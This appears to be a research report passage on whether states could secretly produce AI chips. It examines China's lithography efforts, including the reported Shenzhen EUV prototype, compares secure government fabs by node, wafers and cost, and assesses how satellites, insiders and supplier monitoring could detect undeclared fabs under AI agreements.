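Chinese fabs need lithography machines whose supply other governments cannot cut off. Many of their chips depend on immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a thin film of water and are less advanced than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. A fab can make 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines by exposing the same layer of the chip several times.

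In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was building immersion DUV chipmaking tools. The report, carried by The Standard as *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), relied on one unnamed person for the company's role. The company had no website and had disclosed nothing about its operations, but it had been in corporate records since August 2023, with two state shareholders and registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Records also showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography company that came out of SiCarrier.

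Aishengna thus stayed obscure for almost three years without hiding its legal existence. An analyst could have looked it up at any time but would have needed a reason to search for its name. Once the source supplied one, the records helped support the story.

Reporters still disagreed about how the companies were related. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng. The Financial Times later described Yuliangsheng as a separate SiCarrier spin-off that was building its own machine. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* noted that nobody had confirmed either account on the record.

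The production figures differ as well. The Information, a technology news outlet, expected the unnamed Shanghai manufacturer to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while Yuliangsheng expected to produce 12 by the end of 2026. All of these figures are small beside ASML's 130 a year, which *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) used for comparison. TNW wrote that SMIC and other fabs were testing the Chinese machines but still relied on ASML's for production.

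The Yuliangsheng machine also contained lenses made by the German company Zeiss, according to two unnamed people. Zeiss said it sold lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders suggested the lenses could have come from China's secondhand market. A used lens is harder to trace than a new machine because its maker may not know who owns it. Soviet fabs had similarly depended on Western machines.

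The Financial Times' sources also said Huawei was testing the machine on its own production lines. If they were right, Huawei had its own lines by 2026, though this doesn't show where the lines were or what they produced.

### The Shenzhen lithography prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had secretly built a prototype EUV machine, a tool that only ASML sells. Daily Sabah published the report as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The report's central claims came from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, who said former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's designs.

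ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. The Shenzhen engineers could not match that size, so they made their machine many times larger to get more power, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The main obstacle was the optics, because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors as good as Zeiss's.

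The engineers took parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final buyer. One of the two people and another source said the prototype also contained export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts of lithography machines while a camera at each desk recorded their work.

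The two people said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. Others close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took much longer. It built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercially available chips came in 2019. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, thought China could go faster because it already knew the technology worked.

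#### How the secrecy worked

The state classified the project under national security rules. One veteran engineer from ASML received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by their false names. Another person confirmed that recruits received fake identity cards. The two people said nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building, or even that they were there.

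Huawei helped coordinate a nationwide effort by companies and research institutes that involved thousands of engineers. It kept its own semiconductor teams apart so that each knew little about the others' work. Employees on these teams often slept on site during the working week, and those with more sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones. The public record describes no precautions this strict at the American fabs, where staff could say where they worked.

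The false names could hide little from the specialists. Very few people know how to build an EUV machine, and most of them have worked for ASML or its suppliers. A project that recruits from such a small group will bring together people who already know each other, and their former employer may notice who has left. Two Chinese employees still at ASML told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

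#### What exposed it

Insiders seem to have exposed the machine by talking to reporters. Reuters then found signs of the wider effort in public sources. Lin Nan, who once led ASML's work on light sources, had joined a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Another institute, in Changchun, had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Auction listings showed older ASML equipment for sale in China as late as October 2025.

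A careful reader would have learned from these traces that China was working hard on EUV lithography, but not that there was a prototype in a particular building in Shenzhen, or that it was already producing light. The report did not mention satellite images, which probably would not have helped because the machine was indoors in a city full of electronics factories.

Reuters learned of the prototype less than a year after its completion. The laboratory must have been secret for longer, but its opening date does not appear to be public. China began its drive to recruit chip experts abroad in 2019, so six years is a plausible upper limit on how long the laboratory was secret. Western governments may have known earlier than the press. In April 2025 Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, although Reuters did not connect that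 warning to the Shenzhen laboratory.

The case shows that a state could hide the existence and capability of an important machine for at least several months while many governments and companies were watching for it. It does not show that a state could hide a working fab, which would need several such machines as well as all the other equipment, and would have to run them continuously. If each machine were as large as the prototype, the building would also have to be much bigger than one designed for ASML's machines.

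#### A year later

The prototype seems to have remained an experiment through most of 2026. Reuters wrote in July that it was still years from production, and James said in August that it had made no chips.

Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, has since told international media that China was developing its own EUV equipment, but gave no date for it, according to the Russian-language article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). His statement makes the program less of a secret but does not confirm the Shenzhen machine or the account of false names.

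Some Chinese companies now publicize their progress. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source, claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese, and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. But according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026), the light source's reported performance was far below what a chipmaker needs, and experts doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. The experts were judging a commercial machine, while the 2028 and 2030 dates were for working chips from a prototype, so the forecasts may be closer than they look.

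Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told Jo that the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, thought that state-funded projects were under pressure to show results. Both motives would lead China to exaggerate its abilities. Outsiders judging those abilities therefore have to allow for both exaggeration and secrecy. The Shenzhen story could contain some of each, since the people who told it have not publicly explained why.

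### Chip lines in military institutes

Much less is public about the chip lines that China's military research institutes run themselves. Several of these institutes belong to China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense company. Its 13th institute, in Shijiazhuang, and its 55th, in Nanjing, specialize in compound-semiconductor chips for uses such as radar. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to both in 2018.

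The institutes' existence and general field are therefore known, but no public survey seems to cover their cleanrooms, nodes, staff or output, as GAO's did for American plants. Chinese patents, technical papers and purchase notices may contain more detail, as Soviet journals did for the CIA. There is no public sign that any of the institutes can make advanced AI chips, but with so little information available, that is only weak evidence that none can.

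## Scale, node and cost compared with what AI chips require

Most of the known secure fabs were far smaller than commercial ones, and most used processes that industry had left behind. Whether a small, secret plant could still make AI chips depends on how many wafers the chips would take, what else they need, and why the known plants were small and used old processes.

### The cases side by side

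In the table, "unknown" means there seems to be no public figure, and "lag" means the distance behind the leading edge at the time.

| Plant and years | Owner | Node and lag | Wafers | Staff | Capital cost | Why it closed or survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Meade, 1991 to at least 2006 | NSA | 1,000 to 500 nm; about two generations by the late 1990s | 6-inch; 1,000 a month | Unknown | $125 million; upgrade estimate $1.7 billion | Closed; upgrade too expensive |
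| Trusted Foundry fabs, 2004 to present | IBM, then GlobalFoundries | 32 nm in 2010, almost no lag; 12 nm in 2023, about two generations behind AI chips | At least 1,200 8-inch wafers a year for defense | About 3,000 at one site in 2016; cleared staff unknown | Unknown | Open; commercial customers share the cost |
| Sandia silicon fab, 1988 to present | US government | 350 nm; about 30 years | 6-inch, later 8-inch; 1,000 a year in 2016 | More than 650 in the whole complex | $250 million for equipment | Open; no other source for its chips |
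| DMEA, Sacramento, from 2003 | US government | 1,000 to 350 nm planned; old by design | Size unknown; 10 to 20 a week planned | Unknown | $12 million for equipment | Kept as insurance; present status unclear |
| Lincoln Laboratory, still open | Run by MIT for the US government | 90 nm; about 20 years | 8-inch; starts unknown | About 60 | $40 million for equipment in 2005 | Open; research and prototypes |
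| San Diego, closed 2004 | US Navy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $30 million for equipment | Closed; main customer left |
| Newton Aycliffe, 1991 to present | Companies, then British government | Gallium arsenide; node unknown | Unknown | About 100 in 2024 | Bought for about £20 million | Rescued; no other secure British source |
| Mohali, 1983 to present | Indian government | 180 nm; about 25 years | 8-inch; 700 a month | Unknown | Upgrade of about $505 million | Open; state support |
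| Intel Secure Enclave, 2024 to present | Intel | 18A; no lag | 300 mm; secure share unknown | Unknown | $19.8 billion for the Arizona plants so far | Open; Intel's own products fill the fabs |
| Zelenograd, from 1962 | Soviet government | About 3,000 nm in 1979; estimates of the lag run from 0 to 12 years | Unknown | 12,800 in 1971 | Unknown | Lost its Soviet military role in 1991; Mikron was still making chips in 1996 |
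| Huawei-linked fabs, from about 2022 | Several companies; Huawei reportedly in control | 28 nm or coarser in 2023; claims of 7 nm disputed | Unknown | Unknown | $30 billion in reported state funding | Open |

The costs are not directly comparable. Some cover only equipment, others whole plants, and none of them is adjusted for inflation.

Two American programs have had access to a process at or near the leading edge, one at IBM in 2010 and one at Intel today. In both cases, the company developed the process for its own business. No fab in the table that worked mainly for a government clearly kept up with the leading edge for long, although Zelenograd may have done so in the laboratory.

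### How many wafers a useful number of chips would take

Nvidia's H100 came out in 2022, but chips of its generation still power some of the largest American AI data centers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The H100's main die measures 814 square millimeters, which is close to the maximum size. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says the masks for EUV lithography limit a chip to less than 900 square millimeters.

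A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, enough for 87 such dies if no space were wasted. Because rectangular dies can't fill a circle, a common correction subtracts π × 300 / √(2 × 814), or about 23 dies, for the space lost at the edge, which leaves about 63.

Some of the 63 dies on each wafer will have defects. If the defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies without defects, is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the yield is e^(−0.814), or 44 percent, so about 28 dies on each wafer work. Making 100,000 chips a year would then take about 3,600 wafers, or 300 a month.

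*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) identifies xAI's Colossus as the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 AI chips. The fab could have produced that many in two years. But the leading systems were doubling their power use every year, so each year's output would make up a smaller share of a leading system.

The number of wafers needed depends heavily on the defect rate. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, five times the earlier rate, only 1.7 percent of the dies work, or about one per wafer. Making the same 100,000 chips would then take about 7,700 wafers a month, almost 26 times as many.

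In practice the penalty would be smaller, because a manufacturer can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the chip. AI chips suit this because they consist largely of copies of the same processing block. If such blocks made up 60 percent of the die, with enough spares to cover any defects there, only the other 40 percent would have to be perfect. At the higher defect rate, about 12 dies per wafer would then be usable instead of one, and the fab would need about 670 wafers a month. The 60 percent is an assumption, but the example shows that a fab with fairly poor quality could still produce many AI chips.

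These numbers are within the range of the known secure fabs. The 1,000 six-inch wafers a month at the NSA's Fort Meade fab had the same area as 250 wafers of 300 millimeters. Large chips waste more of a small wafer, and only about 10 would fit on a six-inch one. With a modern process and 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the fab's wafers could still have yielded about 53,000 chips a year. Under the same assumptions, Mohali's 700 eight-inch wafers a month could have yielded about 86,000.

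Neither plant could have run such a process. But a low wafer count alone does not rule out a fab as a source of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even sites with hundreds or low thousands of AI chips may become hard to exempt from monitoring as developers get better at linking separate data centers. At the lower defect rate, about 36 wafers would be enough for 1,000 chips.

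### What a small plant would lack

A plant that started 300 wafers a month would still need nearly every type of machine found in a large fab. The most expensive is the EUV lithography machine. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, which summarizes a 2020 cost model from a research center at Georgetown University, puts the price of one machine at $120 million and the number of EUV layers on a 5-nanometer wafer at up to 14. At that number of layers, 300 wafers would need up to 4,200 exposures a month. A machine that handled 100 wafers an hour would finish them in at most 42 hours and be idle for the rest of the month.

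The owner couldn't safely buy only one machine, though, because a breakdown would stop the whole plant. GAO noted in 2005 that production plants usually have several sets of equipment. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* explains that a large fab can keep spare capacity for repairs at a much lower relative cost than a small one.

The machines also need servicing, normally with help from their manufacturer. Sandia had trouble finding parts for its old tools even though it could buy them openly. The National Academies argue that requiring every component and skill to come from inside the United States would be prohibitively expensive and would probably lose the country its technological lead. An undeclared fab might have to find all its components and skills within its own country, or smuggle in what it could not make.

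#### Memory and packaging

A finished H100 also contains five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to IFP, and its successor, the H200, has six. Each stack consists of several memory dies bonded on top of one another. Making 100,000 H100s would require half a million stacks. If each stack contained eight dies of one square centimeter, the memory would take more than 500 wafers a month even with no defective dies. The memory could therefore need more silicon than the processors.

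The memory would also need a different kind of fab. American Affairs notes that only a handful of memory producers remain, and that they run very large plants. None of the American secure fabs in the table is known to have made this kind of memory. A state could instead stockpile memory, divert it from legal production, or design a chip that uses an ordinary type, though that chip would spend more time waiting for data.

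The processor and its memory then have to go into one package, connected by very fine wiring. In many AI chips they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wires. An old fab could probably make the interposers, which don't need tiny transistors, but attaching the dies without damaging them takes special equipment and practice. Intel has the equipment, while Sandia's packaging line handles much smaller chips in small numbers.

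#### Learning to make chips that work

The 300-wafer estimate assumes a low defect rate, which a small plant would struggle to achieve. Engineers find and fix the causes of defects by processing wafers, so they learn faster at a large fab. TSMC's "mega-fabs" start about 25,000 wafers a month, according to American Affairs. A plant starting 300 a month would take almost seven years to process as many wafers as a mega-fab does in one month.

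It would also have to wait for results. TSMC says production times are long in its "mini-fabs", although each starts about 10,000 wafers a month. Fort Meade typically took 12 weeks to deliver an order, though Rhea wrote that it could finish special orders in three. At 12 weeks, engineers would see the full effect of a change at the start of the process only about four times a year, unless they ran test wafers through a few steps at a time.

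A state with a legal advanced fab might avoid much of this. Intel and TSMC improve a process at one plant until its yields are high, then copy the machines and settings at others, a method Intel calls "copy exactly". A government could in principle do the same with an undeclared plant and bring in experienced staff from the declared one. The second plant would still need its own adjustments, as Sandia's fab did when it changed wafer size, but its staff would not have to develop the process from the beginning.

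### The penalty for using an old node

A state could also try to make AI chips with the kind of process secure fabs already have. The H100's main die has 80 billion transistors. The next table gives estimates of the silicon area that many transistors would take up on other processes, based on the densities of real chips or published figures for each process.

| Process | Transistors per square millimeter | Silicon for 80 billion transistors |
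|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 5 nm family | 98 million | 814 square millimeters |
| Nvidia A100, 7 nm | 66 million | About 1,220 square millimeters |
| Nvidia V100, 12 nm | 26 million | About 3,090 square millimeters |
| Intel, 90 nm | 1.45 million | About 55,200 square millimeters, or 78 percent of a 300 mm wafer |
| NEC, 350 nm | 32,000 | About 2.5 million square millimeters, or 35 wafers of 300 mm |

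Sandia's yearly output of 1,000 six-inch wafers, made at 350 nanometers, would hold about as many transistors as seven H100s. The Fort Meade fab processed 12 times as many wafers a year, but its best process was coarser, so its yearly output would have held fewer transistors than 85 H100s.

Making the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at 90 nanometers would take about 6,500 wafers of 300 millimeters a month, even with no wasted space or defects. The circuits need 68 times the area, but the wafer count is only 22 times the 300 wafers a month in the earlier example, because that example allowed for defects and wasted edges. A designer could split the circuit into many small chips, most of which would work, but moving data between them would take extra time and energy.

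Power use is a bigger problem. The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls roughly in line with the transistor's width. Assuming 1.2 volts at 90 nanometers and 0.75 volts in a modern chip, switching the 90-nanometer transistor would take about 20 times as much energy as switching the modern one. At 350 nanometers and Sandia's 3.3 volts, it would take roughly 1,000 times as much.

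These are rough figures. Sarangi and Baas (2021) found in *DeepScaleTool* that simple scaling rules like this had become less accurate for recent generations. They built a better model from published manufacturing data, but it starts at 130 nanometers, so it doesn't cover a process as old as Sandia's.

The differences in power use are so large that even a big error in the estimates would hardly matter. Colossus used about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 150 megawatts per 100,000. A system that did the same work with 90-nanometer chips would need around 3 gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. At 350 nanometers, it would need about 150 gigawatts.

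Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, similarly estimated that chips made with state-of-the-art technology were at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years as comparable chips made with old technology. CSET's *AI Chips*, a summary of the longer study behind that estimate, attributes this to the huge energy costs of older chips.

A gap of one or two generations is much less serious. Khan counted anything at 16 nanometers or finer as state of the art in 2020, so GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process would have qualified. In CSET's cost model, the same theoretical chip cost $238 to buy from a foundry at 5 nanometers and $331, or 39 percent more, at 16/12 nanometers. The prices imply that a 5-nanometer wafer held about six times as many chips, but the older wafers were much cheaper.

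A good design can make up some of the remaining difference. Khan estimated that chips specialized for AI were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary processors. Some specialized 12-nanometer designs reportedly outperform 7- and 5-nanometer chips on deep-learning tasks. A state using an older process could benefit from such designs, but so could rivals with better fabs.

### What an advanced fab costs now

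A "giga-fab", which starts more than 100,000 wafers a month, costs $20 billion to $30 billion at the most advanced node, according to American Affairs. Intel's unfinished Arizona plants had cost almost $20 billion by mid-2026.

Staff numbers are harder to compare because companies often count several fabs together. When the US Commerce Department finalized its subsidy for TSMC in 2024, it expected the company's first three Arizona fabs to cost more than $65 billion and create about 6,000 manufacturing jobs, or roughly $22 billion and 2,000 jobs per fab. Lincoln Laboratory runs its 90-nanometer line with about 60 people. A small advanced fab would need fewer than 2,000 people, but probably many more than 60, because it would have far more types of machine to maintain.

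The cost would not fall in proportion to the plant's size either. CSET's model gives a capital investment of $16,746 for each 5-nanometer wafer that a fab can process in a year. For the 3,600 wafers in the earlier example, that comes to about $60 million, half the price of one EUV machine. But the model spreads the cost of each machine over the output of a large commercial fab, which a small plant can't do. Such a plant would cost between $60 million and $20 billion, and probably at least billions, but there does not seem to be a published estimate.

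The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that the manufacturing cost per unit of chip area has also risen since 2020.

Even so, a state might be able to afford a very inefficient fab. Suppose a government paid $20 billion for a full-size plant and used it to make only 100,000 AI chips a year. Over five years, the plant would cost $40,000 per chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip including the rest of its hardware. The full cost of the secret chips would be higher, because the $40,000 leaves out wages, materials, memory and process development. But governments have accepted higher costs per chip. Maintaining DMEA's fab cost about $61,000 for every chip or die it delivered.

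### Whether secure fabs have to lag

The National Academies committee found that, with few exceptions, foundries working mainly for the Pentagon were not at the leading edge. It argued that they could not be, because only manufacturers with commercial customers sell enough chips to pay for advanced plants and next-generation research. It thought that as long as foreign companies led the industry, the Pentagon would have to choose between its most trusted chips and the most advanced ones.

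The argument is convincing for a fab that relies on ordinary military orders. But it depends on how much the customer will pay and how many chips it wants, and both were unusually low for the American plants. The NSA could not afford $1.7 billion for its upgrade, while Congress provided $20.4 billion for nuclear weapons work in fiscal 2026 alone. A government that gave secret AI chips the same priority could pay for a leading-edge fab with about a year's funding. It would also want far more chips than the few thousand custom circuits in a typical military order.

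Some of the plants had no reason to use a newer node. Sandia's large transistors help its chips survive radiation, and DMEA's customers wanted copies of old parts. The National Academies note that many commercial designers of specialized chips for small markets have also stayed with older processes, because designs and masks for the newest ones cost so much. The age of the technology at Sandia and DMEA is therefore weak evidence of what a secure fab could achieve if its owner needed AI chips.

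Intel's Secure Enclave, though still unproven in volume production, suggests that security controls do not by themselves keep a process behind.

The Soviet Union invested heavily in military chips and still had trouble making good ones in quantity, which is the strongest evidence that spending and demand are not enough. Export controls may not have been the main cause of that trouble, because the Soviet economy had other weaknesses.

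China's recent experience also suggests that money is not the main limit. The state funding reported for Huawei's network would match American Affairs' highest estimate for a leading-edge giga-fab, but China could not buy the EUV machines for such a fab at any price.

A state in that position could aim for 7 nanometers with older lithography machines. At the densities above, an AI chip would need about one and a half times as much silicon as the H100. Based on CSET's figures, it would use about 40 percent more power than a 5-nanometer chip for the same work. This method also requires repeated exposures, which would slow production and probably lower the yield, but a state that valued secrecy enough could accept all of these drawbacks.

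## How visible the secure fabs were, and to whom

Owners of secure fabs mostly kept their chip designs secret but let outsiders learn that the plants existed. The table compares the cases on the four things a government can hide. It also includes the lithography machine in Shenzhen, which is not a fab but was the best hidden of the known projects.

| Case | Existence | Capability | Designs | Recipients |
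|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, Fort Meade | Known to some engineers by about 1990; advertised from 1993 | Nodes and wafer starts public from a sales talk in the late 1990s; some audit figures still secret | Secret | A few named; intelligence users secret |
| Trusted Foundry | Public by early 2005, through budgets and audits | Nodes advertised; defense output unknown | Secret | Some funding agencies named |
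| Sandia | Public for decades | Process and wafer starts public by 2016, from talks and fact sheets; radiation limits secret | Mostly secret | Three weapons named in 2015; chips per weapon secret |
| Small government lines | Public, through audits and tenders | Cleanroom sizes public in 2005, DMEA's output in 2020, Mohali's machines in 2025 | Mostly unpublished | A few named |
| Intel Secure Enclave | Program public by 2024; most sites unnamed | Node advertised; secure output unknown | Secret | "Military and intelligence" only |
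| Soviet closed plants | Industry partly on show from 1964; plants traced by the CIA | Lag estimated from articles, computers and purchases; output uncertain | Some published, some copied from American chips | Military share poorly known |
| Huawei-linked fabs | Buildings visible to satellites | Claims of 7 nm disputed | Partly public, since Huawei sells the chips | Link to Huawei reported in 2023 and 2025 |
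| Shenzhen lithography prototype | Secret until insiders talked to Reuters in 2025 | Reported at the same time | Reportedly based on ASML's | Not applicable |

Most of the facts about the American and Indian plants came from their owners. Agencies published budgets, audits, contract notices and tenders, and the fabs advertised for customers. Industry also discussed the security rules in public. For example, NDIA's *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group Team 4 White Paper* (2017) recommended a new review process for approving the use of commercial fabs for some military chips. A state that was breaking an agreement would presumably publish none of this, so these sources would be little help in finding an undeclared fab.

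Outsiders could also learn some things without the owner's help. Equipment purchases revealed the Soviet Union's dependence on Western machines, and purchase records helped one outsider confirm that the NSA had a chip plant. Such records showed that someone was equipping a production line, but rarely which building the machines went to. Satellite images of Shenzhen showed new buildings but not who ran them.

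Insiders could explain what a project was for. Vetrov's papers showed what the KGB wanted and could not get, and two people told Reuters what the Shenzhen machine could do. Analysts also learned from finished products. TechInsights, for example, found that SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone. This method works only for chips that are sold.

A few well-placed people often knew more than the public did. Members of Congress received an audit of the NSA's fab decades before the public got a censored copy. The US government had Vetrov's papers four years before it published its fullest account of Soviet equipment purchases. Inspectors would benefit from such knowledge only if somebody shared it, and an intelligence agency might withhold it to protect its source.

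Nuclear inspectors have also had trouble finding secret facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency had very limited means of finding undeclared facilities under its standard agreements. The agency relied partly on voluntary reports, especially from national intelligence agencies, and began using satellite images only in the 1990s, after it had failed to detect some undeclared facilities.

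News of the fabs also came late. Work on the NSA's building had been under way for three or four years by the time May thought the plant was common knowledge. The Financial Times identified the disputed plant in Shenzhen about three years after construction began. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control, that a system that detects a violation only after the damage is done provides information but not a warning. He was writing about secret AI training, but the same is true of fabs.

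### Proposals for finding undeclared fabs

Researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements have written much more about hidden data centers than about hidden fabs. In an early overview, Wasil and colleagues say remote sensors could detect unauthorized chip manufacturing by visual and heat signs, but they discuss the method in detail only for data centers. A year later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cited them in support of monitoring industrial development to find new AI chip fabs. The idea is reasonable, but Wasil and colleagues gave no evidence that such monitoring can detect fabs.

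The satellite images of Shenzhen give the idea some support, since they revealed large new chip plants. But reporters already had reason to look there, and they still needed human sources to say what the plants were for. Nobody seems to have found any of the known fabs by its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as factories that draw power continuously, so steady electricity use would not by itself identify a fab.

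Inspectors also lack a chemical clue to chip production as good as the one they have for uranium enrichment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that centrifuges enriching uranium for weapons scatter unique particles that can be detected some distance away, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. Fabs emit fluorinated chemicals, but it is unclear whether inspectors could use them to find a hidden plant. Even if they could, the emissions might not distinguish an AI chip fab from one making ordinary chips.

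Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on checking how states use large numbers of AI chips. They propose, among other things, building chips that block prohibited work, but note that someone would first have to find the fabs. They expect this to depend mainly on satellite images and on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They say it is unclear how reliable the human methods are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

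Insiders provided the most revealing information about the Soviet industry and the Shenzhen machine, but a foreign government could not have counted on it in either case. A fab could also have fairly few insiders. Baker and colleagues count between 287 and 1,254 named contributors to three well-known AI models, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory staffs its 90-nanometer fab with about 60 people. An advanced fab would need many more, and its builders and suppliers would also know something about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international regulations with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect a covert chip supply chain. The cases make that plausible, but two lucky disclosures cannot show that it is true.

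Watching suppliers is the best-supported way to detect undeclared fabs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists three possible methods, without recommending a policy: monitoring suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of machines and materials, using satellites and other national intelligence methods to look for construction, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. The Soviet record shows why all three would be needed. American officials counted thousands of imported machines but could not say publicly where most of them had gone.

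Supplier monitoring should work better today because there are few suppliers to watch. ASML has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and that TSMC dominates the packaging of advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that such concentration will not last indefinitely. China's efforts to build its own lithography machines could help end it, although those machines reportedly still contain foreign parts.

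Even so, when Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, they found that only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Six would track the production of chips, and three would inspect fabs.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is one of those two. It would also limit chip production and stop it at any fab that inspectors could not monitor. It would use satellites, aircraft, electricity records, interviews and whistleblower protections to find undeclared sites. Its continuous surveillance of declared AI chips is modeled on IAEA practice, but inspectors can install cameras only in plants they know about.

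### The case that a hidden fab would be seen

An optimist could argue that outsiders knew about the secure fabs of the past and would also notice a hidden fab for AI chips, which should be harder to hide because it would be larger and more dependent on suppliers than most of those were.

The premise about past fabs holds mainly for the plants' existence. Outsiders often misjudged what the plants could make, and rarely learned the designs.

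The premise about size is partly true. An AI chip fab need not process more silicon than the NSA's did, as the earlier wafer estimate showed, but it would need far more expensive machines and probably a bigger building. A fab also has a minimum practical size, because even a small one needs nearly every type of machine, while a data center can be as small as a single container. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view that covert fabs would remain easier to detect than the data centers inspectors would also have to find.

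The premise about suppliers is the strongest part of the argument. Even Sandia, which did not need a modern process, had to rebuild its production line when the rest of the industry changed wafer size. A state that wanted AI chips would also need advanced lithography, memory and packaging. The case that someone would notice the purchases is therefore stronger than the case that someone would notice the building.

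### Fabs that nobody found

The most obvious objection is that the record includes only fabs that became known, which makes detection look easier than it was.

Historians could in principle test this by comparing old intelligence estimates with the archives of the states concerned, but there seems to be no public study of this kind for chip plants. Statisticians could also compare separate lists of fabs. If two independent searches found nearly the same plants, few would probably be missing from both. But the lists of Huawei-linked fabs may share sources, and a plant hidden well enough to escape one search would probably escape the other.

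The best reply is to account for every extreme ultraviolet machine instead of relying on the historical sample. ASML knows how many it has made and who bought them. If every machine is in a known fab, no hidden fab is using one. This check doesn't depend on a lucky discovery, but it works only if ASML's records are complete and inspectors can see the machines.

The reply is much weaker for older equipment. A fab can make 7-nanometer chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, and the engineers in Shenzhen bought parts secondhand. The reply would also no longer hold once a state could build suitable machines at home, which is one reason to start counting machines while most still come from abroad.

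Counts of finished chips are not yet precise enough to reveal an undeclared fab. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist and that 15.7 million of them can be traced to the company that owns them. Some of the other 4.5 million have been traced only as far as China, and the rest belong to small or unknown owners. An undeclared fab making 100,000 chips a year would add about 2 percent to that 4.5 million each year. Better records could reduce the uncertainty, but they would not include chips made outside declared fabs.

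### Owners with little to hide

Another weakness of the American evidence is that the government mostly had no reason to hide its fabs' existence. It wanted to attract customers, contractors and recruits, and in Sandia's case perhaps also to convince enemies that American warheads would work. The NSA exhibited its services at engineering conferences, but this shows little about how well it could have hidden its fab.

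One reply is that states with stronger reasons for secrecy also failed to keep their secrets. Soviet officials referred to factories by post-box numbers, but the CIA still estimated production plant by plant. Huawei's partners reportedly registered fabs under other names, but a trade group linked them to Huawei within about a year. The Shenzhen engineers worked under aliases, but reporters learned of their machine less than a year after its completion.

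Only the Shenzhen case is a close match, however. The Soviet Union displayed some of its chips abroad, and the Huawei-linked fabs were visible buildings whose owner was in doubt. The Shenzhen laboratory shows that strict secrecy can fail, but the laboratory may have operated for years before its secrecy failed, and it contained one machine rather than a whole production line.

American experience still helps show what a fab would have to give up to stay secret. A hidden fab could not exhibit at conferences, advertise for engineers, invite public bids or sell its spare capacity openly. These limits would have hurt the NSA, which had trouble using its fab's full capacity. They would matter less to a government that wanted every AI chip it could make, because it would be its own customer, though recruiting and repairs would still be difficult.

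### A secret line inside a declared fab

If a state could make secret AI chips in a fab that inspectors already knew about, there would be no new building for satellites to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes two ways this could happen: the owner could under-report what the declared machines produce, or install undeclared machines. Under-reporting alone would also involve no suspicious equipment purchase.

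This is the most serious objection for the Trusted Foundry model because it already does the hardest part of secret chip production legally. It runs secret designs on a commercial production line whose staff do not need to know what the chips are for, and the orders can be too small to stand out in the plant's total output. A state with such a program would already have security-cleared engineers, secure computers and procedures for limiting what everyone else knew.

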